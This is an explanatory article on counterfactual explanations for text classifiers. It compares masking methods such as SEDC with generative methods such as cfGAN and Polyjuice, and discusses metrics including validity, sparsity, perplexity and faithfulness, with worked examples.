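# Masking versus generating text to explain a classifier: which words change, how many, and what the changes show

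## What is a text counterfactual, and what makes one good?

A text counterfactual is an edited version of a text that a classifier labels differently from the original. A classifier is any program that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Counterfactuals help explain individual decisions. If changing one word turns a positive label into a negative one, the label depended on that word, at least with the rest of the sentence held fixed.

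Methods for finding such edits produce very different results. In *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2024) used several methods to explain how a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a small neural language model, handled the film-review sentence "This is one of Polanski's best films". SEDC, which blanks out words, returned "This is one of MASK MASK MASK". Growing Language, which swaps words for related ones, returned "This is one of Polanski's worst films". cfGAN, which writes a new sentence, returned "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence's all". Only the "worst" version resembles what a person would offer if asked what would have to be different.

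Each counterfactual involves an explained model, the classifier whose decision needs explaining, and a generator, the procedure or model that edits the text. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses both terms. In its set-up, a large language model with up to 70 billion parameters edits the text, while a much smaller BERT classifier decides whether the label has changed. A bad counterfactual may therefore be due mostly to the generator's writing rather than the explained model. Sometimes one model fills both roles. In *Macro* (2026), a language model edits an input to change the label that the same model assigns, which makes the counterfactual a self-explanation.

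### The definition and where it came from

Write x for the original text, f for the explained model, x′ for a candidate edit and d for some measure of distance between texts. A counterfactual solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

A text counterfactual is an edited version of a text that changes the classifier's label while changing as little else as possible. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, require f(x′) = y′, where f is the classifier, x′ is the edited text and y′ is a target label chosen in advance. With two labels, this is the same as requiring any change of label. It is stricter with four news topics, since an edit meant to turn a sports article into a business article may produce one that the classifier labels world news.

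The idea reached text classification in 2014, when Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defined an explanation as a set of words to remove. Their setting was advertising. Firms wanted to keep their ads off pornographic or hateful web pages, and somebody had to be able to justify each blocked page. For a document D in class c, an explanation is a set E of words such that

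1. every word of E occurs in D,
2. removing all of E changes the class, f(D \ E) ≠ c, and
3. removing only part of E does not.

In one of their examples, a page lost its "adult" label after six words were removed: welcome, fiction, erotic, enter, bdsm and adult. "Welcome" makes sense here because it appears on the entry pages of such sites. The third condition makes E an irreducible edit, meaning that E changes the label but no smaller part of it does. This is a weaker requirement than being the shortest edit, because three words can form an irreducible set even when removing some fourth word alone would have changed the label.

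Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, stated the general version, for any kind of input. Their example is a loan: the applicant earned £30,000 and got a refusal, and would have got the loan at £45,000. They look for the "closest possible world" with a different outcome, and find it by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

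The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the original. Raising the weight λ step by step pushes the search towards the target. They also said that Martens and Provost's procedure only removes words and is hard to extend even to adding them.

For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues chose the sum of absolute differences (the L1 distance), with each feature scaled by its typical spread, because it tends to leave most features unchanged. Squared distance favors many small changes, since moving one feature by 2 units gives a distance of 4, while moving two features by 1 unit each gives a total of 2. With absolute differences, both options give 2, so spreading the change across features doesn't reduce the distance.

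The formula also doesn't require x′ to be a sensible input. In one trial by Wachter and colleagues, which used squared distance and didn't restrict values, the search produced a law student whose race, a variable coded 0 or 1, was 0.3. They warned that it is at least as important for the solution to come from a *possible* world as from a close one. cfGAN's sentence has a similar problem.

### Validity

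Four criteria do most of the work in judging text counterfactuals: validity, sparsity, readability and faithfulness. Validity, or the label flip rate, is the share of inputs for which the method's output really changes the explained model's label:

$$\text{validity} = \frac{\text{inputs whose edited version gets a different label}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

Published flip rates are not always comparable. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, count only edits that reach the target label. *iFlip* also searches for a target label, but its reported rate counts any change of label, which makes the rate equal or higher. The survey also divides by the number of counterfactuals generated, so an input for which a method returns nothing may not be counted. For example, xSPELLS returned nothing for the Polanski sentence. Some of the studies in the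 survey let human annotators or a different classifier judge the new label, which is reasonable for making training data, but explaining a model requires that model's own label.

Validity also conflicts with closeness, because small edits often fail to change the label. Wang and colleagues report results on news articles, using the language model Qwen3-32B to generate edits and BERT as the classifier. FIZLE, which uses a single prompt asking for a minimal edit, changed the label for 16.4% of articles, with an average similarity to the original of 0.864. Their own strongest variant, which sends failed edits back with feedback, changed 97.5% of labels, with a similarity of 0.465.

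### Sparsity, and how it differs from proximity

Sparsity is how few words differ between the input and the counterfactual. The usual count is the word-level edit distance, or Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of x and the first j words of x′, then

$$D(i,j) = \min\{\,D(i{-}1,j)+1,\; D(i,j{-}1)+1,\; D(i{-}1,j{-}1)+\mathbb{1}[x_i \neq x'_j]\,\},$$

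starting from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j.

For the Polanski sentence a pencil will do. The original has seven words. SEDC puts blanks in place of "Polanski's", "best" and "films", which makes three substitutions, or 3 of 7 words. Growing Language replaces "best" with "worst": 1 of 7. Leaving aside the lost capital letter, cfGAN keeps "this is one of" and then puts four words where three stood, none of them matching. That makes three substitutions and one insertion, 4 edits, if "intelligence's" counts as one word. (Splitting off the 's in every version gives 4 for the masked sentence and 5 for the garbled one, so the gap stays the same.)

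Sparsity alone cannot rank explanations. The number of changed words puts "worst" well ahead, but it barely separates a sentence with three words missing from a nonsense sentence. It also produces ties, because Growing Net, another method in the same study, changed "best" to "ill", which is also 1 of 7 words.

One problem with sparsity is that it ignores the size of each change. Proximity measures how far the edit moves the input. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) defines sparsity as the number of features that differ and proximity as the sum of the differences. Raising an applicant's income by £1 and raising it by £100,000 each change one feature, so the two edits differ only in proximity. *NICE* (2021) treats sparsity as a special case of proximity, and also criticises it as a very rough measure. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual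 Explanations* (2026), some methods minimise the set of changed features, while others allow broader changes as long as the overall shift stays small.

For text, proximity means how far the meaning moves, and the standard measure is embedding similarity. An encoder, a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each text into a vector e(x), its embedding. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

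$$\text{sim}(x,x') = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(x')\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Both *iFlip* and *Macro* report this score as "minimality", so a recent paper's claim of minimal edits may not be based on a word count.

Embedding similarity can miss negation, which makes it a weak measure for counterfactuals. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in "may be available" and "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem to similarity scores that mostly reflect topic and leave out negation. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Tosun and Ezerceli, 2026) reports that embeddings also cannot reliably distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

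A counterfactual for a sentiment classifier usually has to reverse the meaning somewhere, so a perfect measure of meaning would penalize an edit that changes "best" to "worst". Embedding similarity can give such an edit a high score, partly because it is insensitive to the reversal. It is better read as a check that the text has stayed on the same subject.

### Readability

Readability is how natural the counterfactual is as language. Papers often call it plausibility or fluency. The direct way to measure it is to ask people, which is expensive and hard to reproduce, so most studies use perplexity, a language model's average surprise at a text. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁ to tₙ,

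$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, the same as picking each token at random from fifty equally likely options. In principle, text with lower perplexity is more natural.

*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested the principle on 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles, which should all score well, using a large version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Perplexity varied widely for texts under 25 tokens, mostly between 100 and 1,000, and fell as texts grew longer. Repeating the last ten tokens of each text twelve times, which ruins it, cut the average perplexity from 412 to under 5. In a version of the collection not filtered by length, deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average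 from 169 to 280.

Perplexity is therefore least stable for texts as short as a seven-word review sentence. The scores of Delaunay and colleagues support this concern, since they rank cfGAN as the *most* natural of the six methods. Perplexity is also hard to interpret for masked texts, because a blank is not a word, and the probability a language model assigns to a placeholder mostly reflects how rarely the placeholder appears in ordinary writing.

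*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes a partial fix, which divides the square of a diversity score by the logarithm of the perplexity so that repetitive text no longer scores well just because it is predictable. This measure would not flag cfGAN's sentence, in which no pair of neighbouring words occurs twice, and for short texts there is still no good substitute for reading the output.

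### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually drove the explained model's decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts this with plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. (Above, a plausible counterfactual was one that reads naturally.) An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper warns that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences.

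The explained model labels a valid counterfactual differently from the original text, and anyone with access to the model can check this. A free-text explanation such as "the review is positive because it praises the director" can't be checked in the same way. But a changed label shows only that the whole edit was enough to change it. It doesn't show that the edited words were responsible for the original decision, or that the untouched words played no part. In discussing discrimination, Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes an applicant's race is evidence that race mattered, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that it didn't.

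The Polanski outputs have this problem. Growing Language changed the label without changing the director's name, whereas SEDC blanked "best", "films" and "Polanski's". If SEDC's set is irreducible, blanking only "best" and "films" did not change the label, so the name belongs in that explanation. Both edits are valid, but they suggest different accounts of what the classifier relies on.

No formula settles which account is right, because nobody can observe the model's reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and that validation remains an open problem. Faithfulness should still take priority when the other criteria conflict, because a short, fluent explanation is of little use if it describes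 something the model did not do. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, treats correctness and completeness as foundational and ranks brevity and appeal to human readers below them.

### Three families, and two meanings of "transparent"

Early studies paid people to write counterfactuals. One project in the survey by Wang and colleagues needed four to five minutes and about $0.80 for each. Automatic methods fall into three families:

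- A masking method searches for words whose removal, or replacement by a blank token, changes the label.
- A generative method has a generative model write the counterfactual as a new text.
- An infilling method chooses positions in the original text and puts other words there, leaving the rest untouched.

SEDC is a masking method, cfGAN a generative one and Growing Language an infilling one.

Delaunay and colleagues instead sort methods by how they search, from transparent to opaque. A transparent method edits the words directly. If the text is represented as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each vocabulary word and a column for each position, each edit removes or adds a 1. An opaque method first maps the text into a latent space, where a neural network represents texts as vectors of numbers. It then adds noise ε and maps the result back to words: z = g⁻¹(g(x) + ε), where x is the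 original text, z is the new text and g is the mapping into the latent space. Even a little noise can change the sentence substantially.

"Transparent" could equally describe the result, meaning an edit that a reader can understand at a glance. The two properties do not coincide in the Polanski sentence.

| Method | The search, as Delaunay and colleagues class it | Output | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
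| SEDC | fully transparent | This is one of MASK MASK MASK | 3 |
| Growing Net | fully transparent | This is one of Polanski's ill films | 1 |
| Growing Language | partially transparent | This is one of Polanski's worst films | 1 |
| Polyjuice | partially opaque | This is one of Polanski's worst movies | 2 |
| cfGAN | fully opaque | this is one of shot kingdom intelligence's all | 4 |

Polyjuice, a language model that takes instructions such as "negation", produces a clear edit through a search that nobody can fully follow. SEDC's search is the easiest of the five to follow, but readers have to guess how the classifier would have responded to other words in those three places. Being able to retrace the search adds little for someone who only reads the output, but an auditor who has to vouch for the explanation may need to retrace it.

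## How do masking methods find the words that matter?

A masking method looks for an irreducible set of words whose removal changes the label. Martens and Provost defined these sets for classifiers that ignore word order. Such a classifier receives a document as a list of numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary. The number may be a plain count or a tf-idf score, which is the count multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer words. Words not in the document have the value zero. Removing a word therefore means setting its number to zero, which removes every occurrence at once.

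Testing whether masking a given set of words changes the label takes one run of the classifier, but finding such a set is harder. The obvious approach is to try each word, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on until the label changes. The seven words of the Polanski sentence form only 127 sets, but a page with 100 different words has about 75 million sets of five words and 2.5 × 10¹⁷ sets of fifteen. Martens and Provost considered this exhaustive search practical only for very short texts, such as tweets and search queries.

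### SEDC step by step

SEDC, their search procedure, skips most of these sets by using the classifier's score. Most classifiers compute a number, such as a probability, and assign the label according to whether that number exceeds a threshold. The score therefore shows whether a removal has moved the document closer to a different label, even if the label is still the same. The search has five steps:

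1. Remove each word on its own and record the new score. Any word whose removal changes the label is an explanation by itself.
2. Among all the sets tried so far that did not change the label, take the one that lowered the score most.
3. Extend this set by one more word in every possible way, leaving out any extension that contains an explanation already found.
4. Score each extension. Those that change the label are explanations, and the others become candidates for step 2.
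5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, by default 30 times.

The pruning in step 3 follows from the definition of an irreducible set. If removing "hate" and "furious" changes the label, then the set "hate", "furious" and "never" cannot be irreducible, so there is no reason to test it.

A small invented classifier shows the search at work. Its score for a film review is

$$s = -0.3 + 1.2\,[\text{best}] + 0.4\,[\text{Polanski's}] + 0.1\,[\text{films}],$$

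where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. Other words have no effect, and the label is positive when the score is above 0. "This is one of Polanski's best films" scores 1.4.

| Words removed | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.4 | positive |
| films | 1.3 | positive |
| Polanski's | 1.0 | positive |
| best | 0.2 | positive |
| best, films | 0.1 | positive |
| best, Polanski's | −0.2 | negative |

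Removing "best" lowers the score most, so SEDC first tries removing it together with other words. Removing "best" and "films" doesn't change the label, but removing "best" and "Polanski's" does. That pair is the only explanation for this sentence.

The director's name has a third of the weight of "best", yet the two words appear in the explanation on equal terms. A set of words does not show how much each one contributed. (A method that could put another word in place of "best" might need only one edit.)

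### When the search finds the smallest set

For a linear classifier like this one, Martens and Provost proved that no explanation is smaller than the first one SEDC finds. The proof rests on the fact that each word's contribution to the score, w_j, is the same whichever other words are present. Removing a set E therefore changes the score from s to

$$s - \sum_{j \in E} w_j .$$

SEDC removes the words with the largest contributions first, so at each step it has lowered the score as much as removing that many words can. If it needs k words to change the label, then removing the k − 1 largest contributors was not enough, and no other set of k − 1 words lowers the score more. So no explanation has fewer than k words.

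The result also holds for tf-idf scores and for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. It also means the search takes little computation. Finding a fifteen-word explanation for a 100-word page takes 100 + 99 + … + 86 = 1,395 runs of the classifier.

In a nonlinear classifier, a word's contribution depends on which other words are present, and the proof no longer works. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give a scoring function that shows what can go wrong, although they use it to criticise importance scores. It has three features, each equal to 1 when present:

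$$Y = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3 .$$

The decision changes only if Y falls below 1. With all three features present, Y is 22. Removing A₃ lowers it to 2, while removing A₁ or A₂ lowers it only to 11, so SEDC removes A₃ first. Removing A₁ as well brings Y to 1, and the decision changes only after A₂ is also removed and Y reaches 0. But removing just A₁ and A₂ also gives 0, so A₃ has no effect on the decision even though it has the largest effect on Y.

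Martens and Provost add a final check that drops any unnecessary words from the set, though it found none in their experiments. The check only removes words, so it cannot find a smaller explanation made up of different ones. Suppose a classifier treats "superb" and "masterpiece" as interchangeable, so that removing one makes no difference while the other is still there. A search that always removes the word that lowers the score most will skip both and collect weaker words, even if removing the pair would have changed the label.

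There is probably no fast method that always finds the smallest set. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied the smallest number of yes-or-no features one must flip to change a decision. For linear models, taking the features in order of importance is enough to find it. For neural networks the problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

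Their version allows adding features as well as removing them, but the problem is no easier when features can only be removed. One can rewrite any such network so that an input of 1 means "leave this feature as it is" and 0 means "flip it", so every flip becomes a removal. These results concern the worst case, and a trained text classifier may be much easier to explain.

The smallest set may also not be the most useful. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. Telling him that a woman would have received no warning doesn't help him. Their version of SEDC lets the user assign a cost to each feature and looks for the largest change in score per unit of cost. If the user gives sex an infinite cost, the search changes other features instead, such as daily habits.

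### How many words a web page needs

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Half of the pages had adult content. They trained a linear and a nonlinear support vector machine, a type of classifier that was standard for text at the time. The linear one classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly, and the nonlinear one 93.3%. Martens and Provost then looked for explanations of at most 30 words for pages that the classifiers had labelled as adult.

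| | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Pages explained | 84% | 82% |
| Average words in the smallest explanation | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Average number of explanations found per page | 25 | 28 |
| Average time to the first explanation | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

For the linear classifier, the theorem guarantees that 15.1 words is the minimum for the pages explained, so a better search could not shorten these explanations. They are this long because the pages contain that much evidence. The unexplained pages would have needed more than 30 words.

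For the nonlinear classifier, 11.1 words is only an upper limit. Martens and Provost tried to shorten the explanations by exchanging groups of words for smaller groups of other words, which saved one word in fewer than 1% of cases. But they didn't try this when there were more than 5,000 combinations to check, and exchanging three words on a 100-word page already gives 147,440. The test therefore gives little evidence about larger exchanges. The nonlinear search was slower mainly because each run of that classifier took longer.

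Pages that the linear classifier had wrongly labelled as adult were easier to explain, which is useful because people mostly ask for explanations when a decision looks wrong. SEDC explained 90.3% of them, using 9.2 words on average, compared with 76.0% and 15.3 words for pages that really were adult. The mistakes seem to have rested on less evidence. Removing just "searches" and "airline" changed the label of one of these pages. Neither word is related to adult content, so the explanation points to a fault in the classifier or its training data.

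The explanations for a page differ less than their number suggests. One page had the explanation "welcome, fiction, erotic, enter, bdsm, adult", and the next two explanations only replaced "enter" with "erotica" or "kinky". Such overlap is expected from a search that extends the same partial set of words in every possible way.

Explanations for different pages varied much more. Those for 100 pages used 810 different words. Even the 2,000 words with the highest weights in the linear classifier would not have been enough to explain half of the pages. A general list of important words is therefore a poor substitute for explaining each page separately.

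### Ranking the words first

Another way to find a set is to rank all the words by importance and then remove them in order, starting with the most important. *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) introduces two such methods, built from LIME and SHAP, popular tools that score each feature's importance to a single prediction.

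LIME makes thousands of copies of the document with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. SHAP estimates each word's Shapley value, which is the word's effect on the score averaged over every order in which the words could be added to an empty document. LIME-C and SHAP-C, where C stands for "counterfactual", take the words as ranked by LIME or SHAP and remove the top word, then the top two, and so on until the label changes.

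This determines how many words of a ranked list to show, but the result depends on the ranking. In the three-feature function above, the Shapley value of A₃ is 10, while A₁ and A₂ have 6 each. SHAP-C would remove A₃ first and end up with all three features in its explanation, although A₃ does not affect the decision. Ramon and colleagues say that neither method guarantees an irreducible set.

They compared the two methods with SEDC on 13 datasets, allowing at most 30 features and five minutes per explanation. SEDC stopped at its first explanation or after 50 rounds of extension. The average shares of cases explained were:

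| | SEDC | LIME-C | SHAP-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 99.3% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Nonlinear models | 88.7% | 92.7% | 90.6% |

SEDC's lower share for nonlinear models comes from the ten datasets that record behaviour, such as films watched or pages liked on Facebook. The other three datasets contain text, two of them tweets and one newsgroup posts. With nonlinear classifiers, SEDC explained every case in these three, and the median explanation was a single word for all three methods. A baseline that picked words at random, keeping those that lowered the score, needed two or three words for the tweets and eight for the newsgroup posts. SEDC was the fastest, with median times of 0.1 seconds or less, while LIME-C took between 0.9 and 1.9 seconds.

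On some of the behavioural data, removing any single feature left the score unchanged, so SEDC chose features arbitrarily and ran out of rounds. This is the same difficulty as with "superb" and "masterpiece". LIME's random copies lack many features at once, so they can reveal effects that no single removal shows. This may explain why LIME-C did better on these data.

*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) presents FRED, a method that estimates the effect of whole sets of words. FRED makes about 3,000 copies of a text, giving each word an even chance of being masked or replaced. For every set of up to ten words, it compares the average score of all copies with the average of those that lack the whole set. It returns the smallest set that lowers the score by at least 15%. For linear models, FRED again takes the words with the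 largest contributions first.

A drop of 15% may leave the label unchanged, so FRED's set is not always a counterfactual. The method separately lists the copies whose label changed. The estimates also become unreliable for larger sets. Only about one copy in 1,024 lacks all of a given ten words, so the average for such a set comes from roughly three copies.

### Masking parts of a prompt

The same idea can explain why a language model writes a certain kind of text. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) add a classifier that rates the output, for example as toxic or not toxic, because a language model produces text and not a label. They then explain the language model and the classifier together as one model. Because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, they run the prompt many times and combine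 the ratings into one score.

Let S be the prompt, y₁ to yₙ the texts that the language model writes in response, and c the classifier. One possible score is the average rating:

$$s(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(y_i).$$

The user chooses a threshold τ and asks for an explanation when s(S) > τ. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is an irreducible set of prompt elements that brings the score below τ when masked. The elements can be words, sentences or whole documents. Goethals and colleagues replace them with underscores, so that the language model can tell that something is hidden. (The blanks may themselves affect what the model writes.)

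In one example, GPT-2 received the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative in sentiment but some were positive, so a single run could not show the effect of "horrible". The average sentiment was negative, and removing "horrible" from the prompt raised it above zero. With a threshold of zero on the average, "horrible" is therefore an explanation.

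Many stories were still negative without it. A user who wanted very negative stories to be rare would have needed a different score, which might have led to another explanation or none. For toxic output, which is rare, Goethals and colleagues used the share of toxic texts as the score, with a threshold of 5 in 100.

The PCE-1 algorithm first masks each element on its own and samples new outputs. If masking an element brings the score below the threshold, that element is an explanation. PCE-1 then combines the remaining elements, trying all pairs before any group of three and starting with the most promising combinations of each size. Like SEDC, it skips sets that contain an explanation already found. It stops after finding five explanations or running for 60 seconds.

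This is close to the exhaustive search that Martens and Provost ruled out for web pages, but with a time limit. A ten-word headline has only 45 pairs of words, but testing each pair with ten outputs requires 450 new texts.

Goethals and colleagues tried PCE-1 on two small open language models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. The explanations were short:

| Property of the output | Element | Average length, LLaMA | Average length, OLMo |
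|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning news story | word | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Toxic text | word | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Negative story | sentence | 2.16 | 2.22 |

These lengths are not comparable with the 15 words for a web page. PCE-1 tries the smallest sets first and stops at five explanations, so it never finds a longer explanation for a prompt that has five single-word ones. In the last row, the two elements are whole sentences.

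The news test can also pick out a word by chance, because it used only ten outputs per masked prompt and a threshold of five. Suppose a headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time, and masking any one of its words makes no difference. Each masked version has a 17% chance of producing four or fewer right-leaning stories. With ten words to test, the chance that at least one word looks like an explanation is 84%.

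Some of the reported effects are too large for this. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", eight of OLMo's ten stories leaned right. With "Trump" masked, none did. But masking "to" left only one, and it is hard to see how "to" could be a reason for a political slant.

Tests on new headlines give better evidence that the words matter. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the prompts. They picked 100 unused headlines that contained many of these words. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for randomly chosen ones. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the 49.8% to 31.4%.

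That test did not check what happens when *other* words are replaced with synonyms, but a similar test on negative stories included such a control. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered the average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the drop therefore came from paraphrasing itself rather than the choice of sentences, although in about a third of cases the random sentence was also part of an explanation.

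### What removal cannot express

Removing words can show that something in the text counted towards a decision, but not that the decision depended on something missing. For example, the invented film classifier gives "This is a long story" a score of −0.3 and a negative label. None of these words has any weight, so removing them can't change the label. The label is negative because the review contains no words with positive weight. Adding one such word, "best", would raise the score to 0.9.

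Martens and Provost avoid the problem by explaining only non-default decisions. In their application, a page counts as harmless unless there is evidence against it. If someone asks why a page was not blocked, the answer is often that it contained none of the many word combinations that would have led to blocking. This restriction suits advertising, where site owners and advertisers mostly ask about blocked pages, but it works less well for film reviews, where a negative label needs explaining as much as a positive one.

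Removal can still explain a default decision when the text contains evidence for both classes. Martens and Provost found explanations for all 46 adult pages that their classifier had missed. Removing "watch" and "bikini" from one page was enough to get it flagged, because these words had outweighed the evidence of adult content. They expected such explanations to be fairly meaningless for pages that really are harmless, since explaining those would amount to deleting everything except a few suspicious words.

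Martens and Provost always set a feature to zero. Fernández-Loría and colleagues extend the method by allowing other reference values, such as the average, so an explanation can be that a bank refused credit because the applicant's income was below average. For words, they still consider zero the sensible value, so the change doesn't add words to the text.

Language models can have default behaviour too. If a model leans right whatever the prompt, masking parts of the prompt will not bring the score below the threshold, and PCE-1 will return nothing. Goethals and colleagues consider this informative because it suggests that the cause lies in the model, not the wording. But PCE-1 also returns nothing when it runs out of time before reaching a large enough set, so an empty result alone does not show where the cause lies.

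## How do generative methods write a counterfactual?

A generative method can add praise to a review that contains none, which removing words cannot do. But it generates the whole text again and may change words that should stay the same, whereas a masking method leaves every unmasked word in place. A generative method therefore needs a way to keep the result close to the original, such as a term in the loss (the quantity that training reduces), an instruction to the model, or a choice among finished texts.

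The earliest generative methods, from around 2020, moved through a latent space or steered small language models. Newer ones prompt a large language model.

### Moving through a latent space

xSPELLS, by Lampridis and colleagues, and CounterfactualGAN (cfGAN), by Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021), both follow the formula given earlier for opaque methods, z = g⁻¹(g(x) + ε), where g is an encoder and g⁻¹ a decoder. As Delaunay and colleagues describe them, both keep changing the vector until it crosses the explained model's decision boundary, the border between two labels.

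xSPELLS uses a variational autoencoder, an encoder and a decoder trained together. The encoder assigns each text a small cloud of vectors, and the decoder has to rebuild the text from a random vector v in that cloud. The standard loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim q(v \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid v)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(v \mid x)\,\|\,p(v)\big),$$

where q(v | x) is the cloud for text x, p(x | v) is the probability that the decoder writes x from v, and p(v) is a fixed bell-shaped distribution. The first term is small when the decoder rebuilds the text well. The second measures how far the cloud is from the fixed distribution. It pulls the clouds of different texts together, so that vectors lying between them also decode to something like language. To explain a decision, xSPELLS adds Gaussian noise to the vector.

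cfGAN starts from the vectors of a pretrained language model and learns which change to make, using a conditional generative adversarial network. In such a network, one part produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones, so each improves against the other. "Conditional" means that the first part also receives a target, such as the desired label. Delaunay and colleagues had to train cfGAN separately on each of their datasets, which took between 72 and 113 minutes. After that it wrote a counterfactual in about a second.

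A small ε does not guarantee a small edit. The loss trains the autoencoder to rebuild x from vectors inside the cloud for x, but a counterfactual usually has to come from a vector outside it, where the loss has no term for how many words of x are kept. Unlike the grid of zeros and ones that a transparent method edits, the vector also has no separate entry for each word, so changing one number can affect the whole sentence.

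Decoders that write one word at a time make this worse, because each word depends on the ones before it. Suppose a decoder always picks the most likely word, and gives "this" a probability of 0.51 as the first word and "it" a probability of 0.49. A tiny change in the vector can make "it" more likely than "this", and the decoder might then write "it ranks among his finest work" instead of "this is one of Polanski's best films".

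*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* shows that xSPELLS can write counterfactuals that are far from the original text. The 2023 paper lists five for the four-word product review "i love this story". One, "just terrible music and", replaces all four words. Another, "i would recommend this book, but it s not like hepburn", takes nine word edits, and the other three take nine or ten.

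Most of this drift seems to have little to do with changing the label. xSPELLS also returns "factuals", nearby texts that keep the original label, and one of these, "i love this song to the collection of it s wonderful", was eight edits away from the original. XPROA, the method that the same paper proposes, produced factuals such as "i love this book" and "i love the story", each one word away from the original. So generated texts can stay close, at least when the label does not have to change.

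xSPELLS partly makes up for the distance by listing the most common words in each group. "Love" was the most common word in the factuals and was not among the top three in the counterfactuals, which suggests that it mattered. "Story" was near the top in both groups, so its presence says little. This is weaker evidence than a single edit with everything else held fixed, because the groups differ in many other words too.

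This search limits the size of its changes only by stopping once the label changes. That limits the distance travelled in the latent space, but does not directly limit the number of words replaced. Delaunay and colleagues conclude that existing latent-space methods do not seem optimised for sparsity.

### Steering a language model

*Generate Your Counterfactuals* (Madaan, Padhi and colleagues, 2021) introduced GYC, which steers the language model GPT-2 towards a chosen condition, such as a sentiment, a type of name or a semantic role (who performs an action, for example). GYC first uses gradient descent, which adjusts a set of numbers in small steps, until GPT-2 reproduces the original text (*Robust Text Perturbation*, 2021). The steering therefore starts from the unchanged text, which is the main link between the output and the original.

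*Robust Text Perturbation* presents a related method, CASPer, in which a parameter θ controls how the text changes. A loss L measures how far the output is from, say, negative sentiment. Each step moves θ in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where η is the size of the step. If the loss comes from the explained model, that model influences the writing as it happens. *TIGTEC* (2023) describes a method of this kind, which learns changes to the latent vectors of a model such as BART until the classifier's label changes. One could add a loss term for distance from the original, but the number of changed words moves in jumps and has no useful gradient. The term would have to use a smooth substitute, such as distance between vectors, which brings back the problem of the latent space.

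Polyjuice relies on training examples instead. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences, meaning that they continued its training on this narrower material. The model receives a sentence, a marker and a control code that names a type of change, and then writes the altered sentence. There are eight codes. One of them, "delete", removes a short phrase. The others did the following to the sentence "A dog is embraced by the woman":

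| Control code | Output | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman | 1 |
| lexical | A dog is attacked by the woman | 1 |
| insert | A dog is embraced by the little woman | 1 |
| shuffle | A woman is embraced by the dog | 2 |
| restructure | A dog is hugging the woman | 2 |
| quantifier | Three dogs are embraced by the woman | 3 |
| resemantic | A dog is wrapped in a blanket | 4 |

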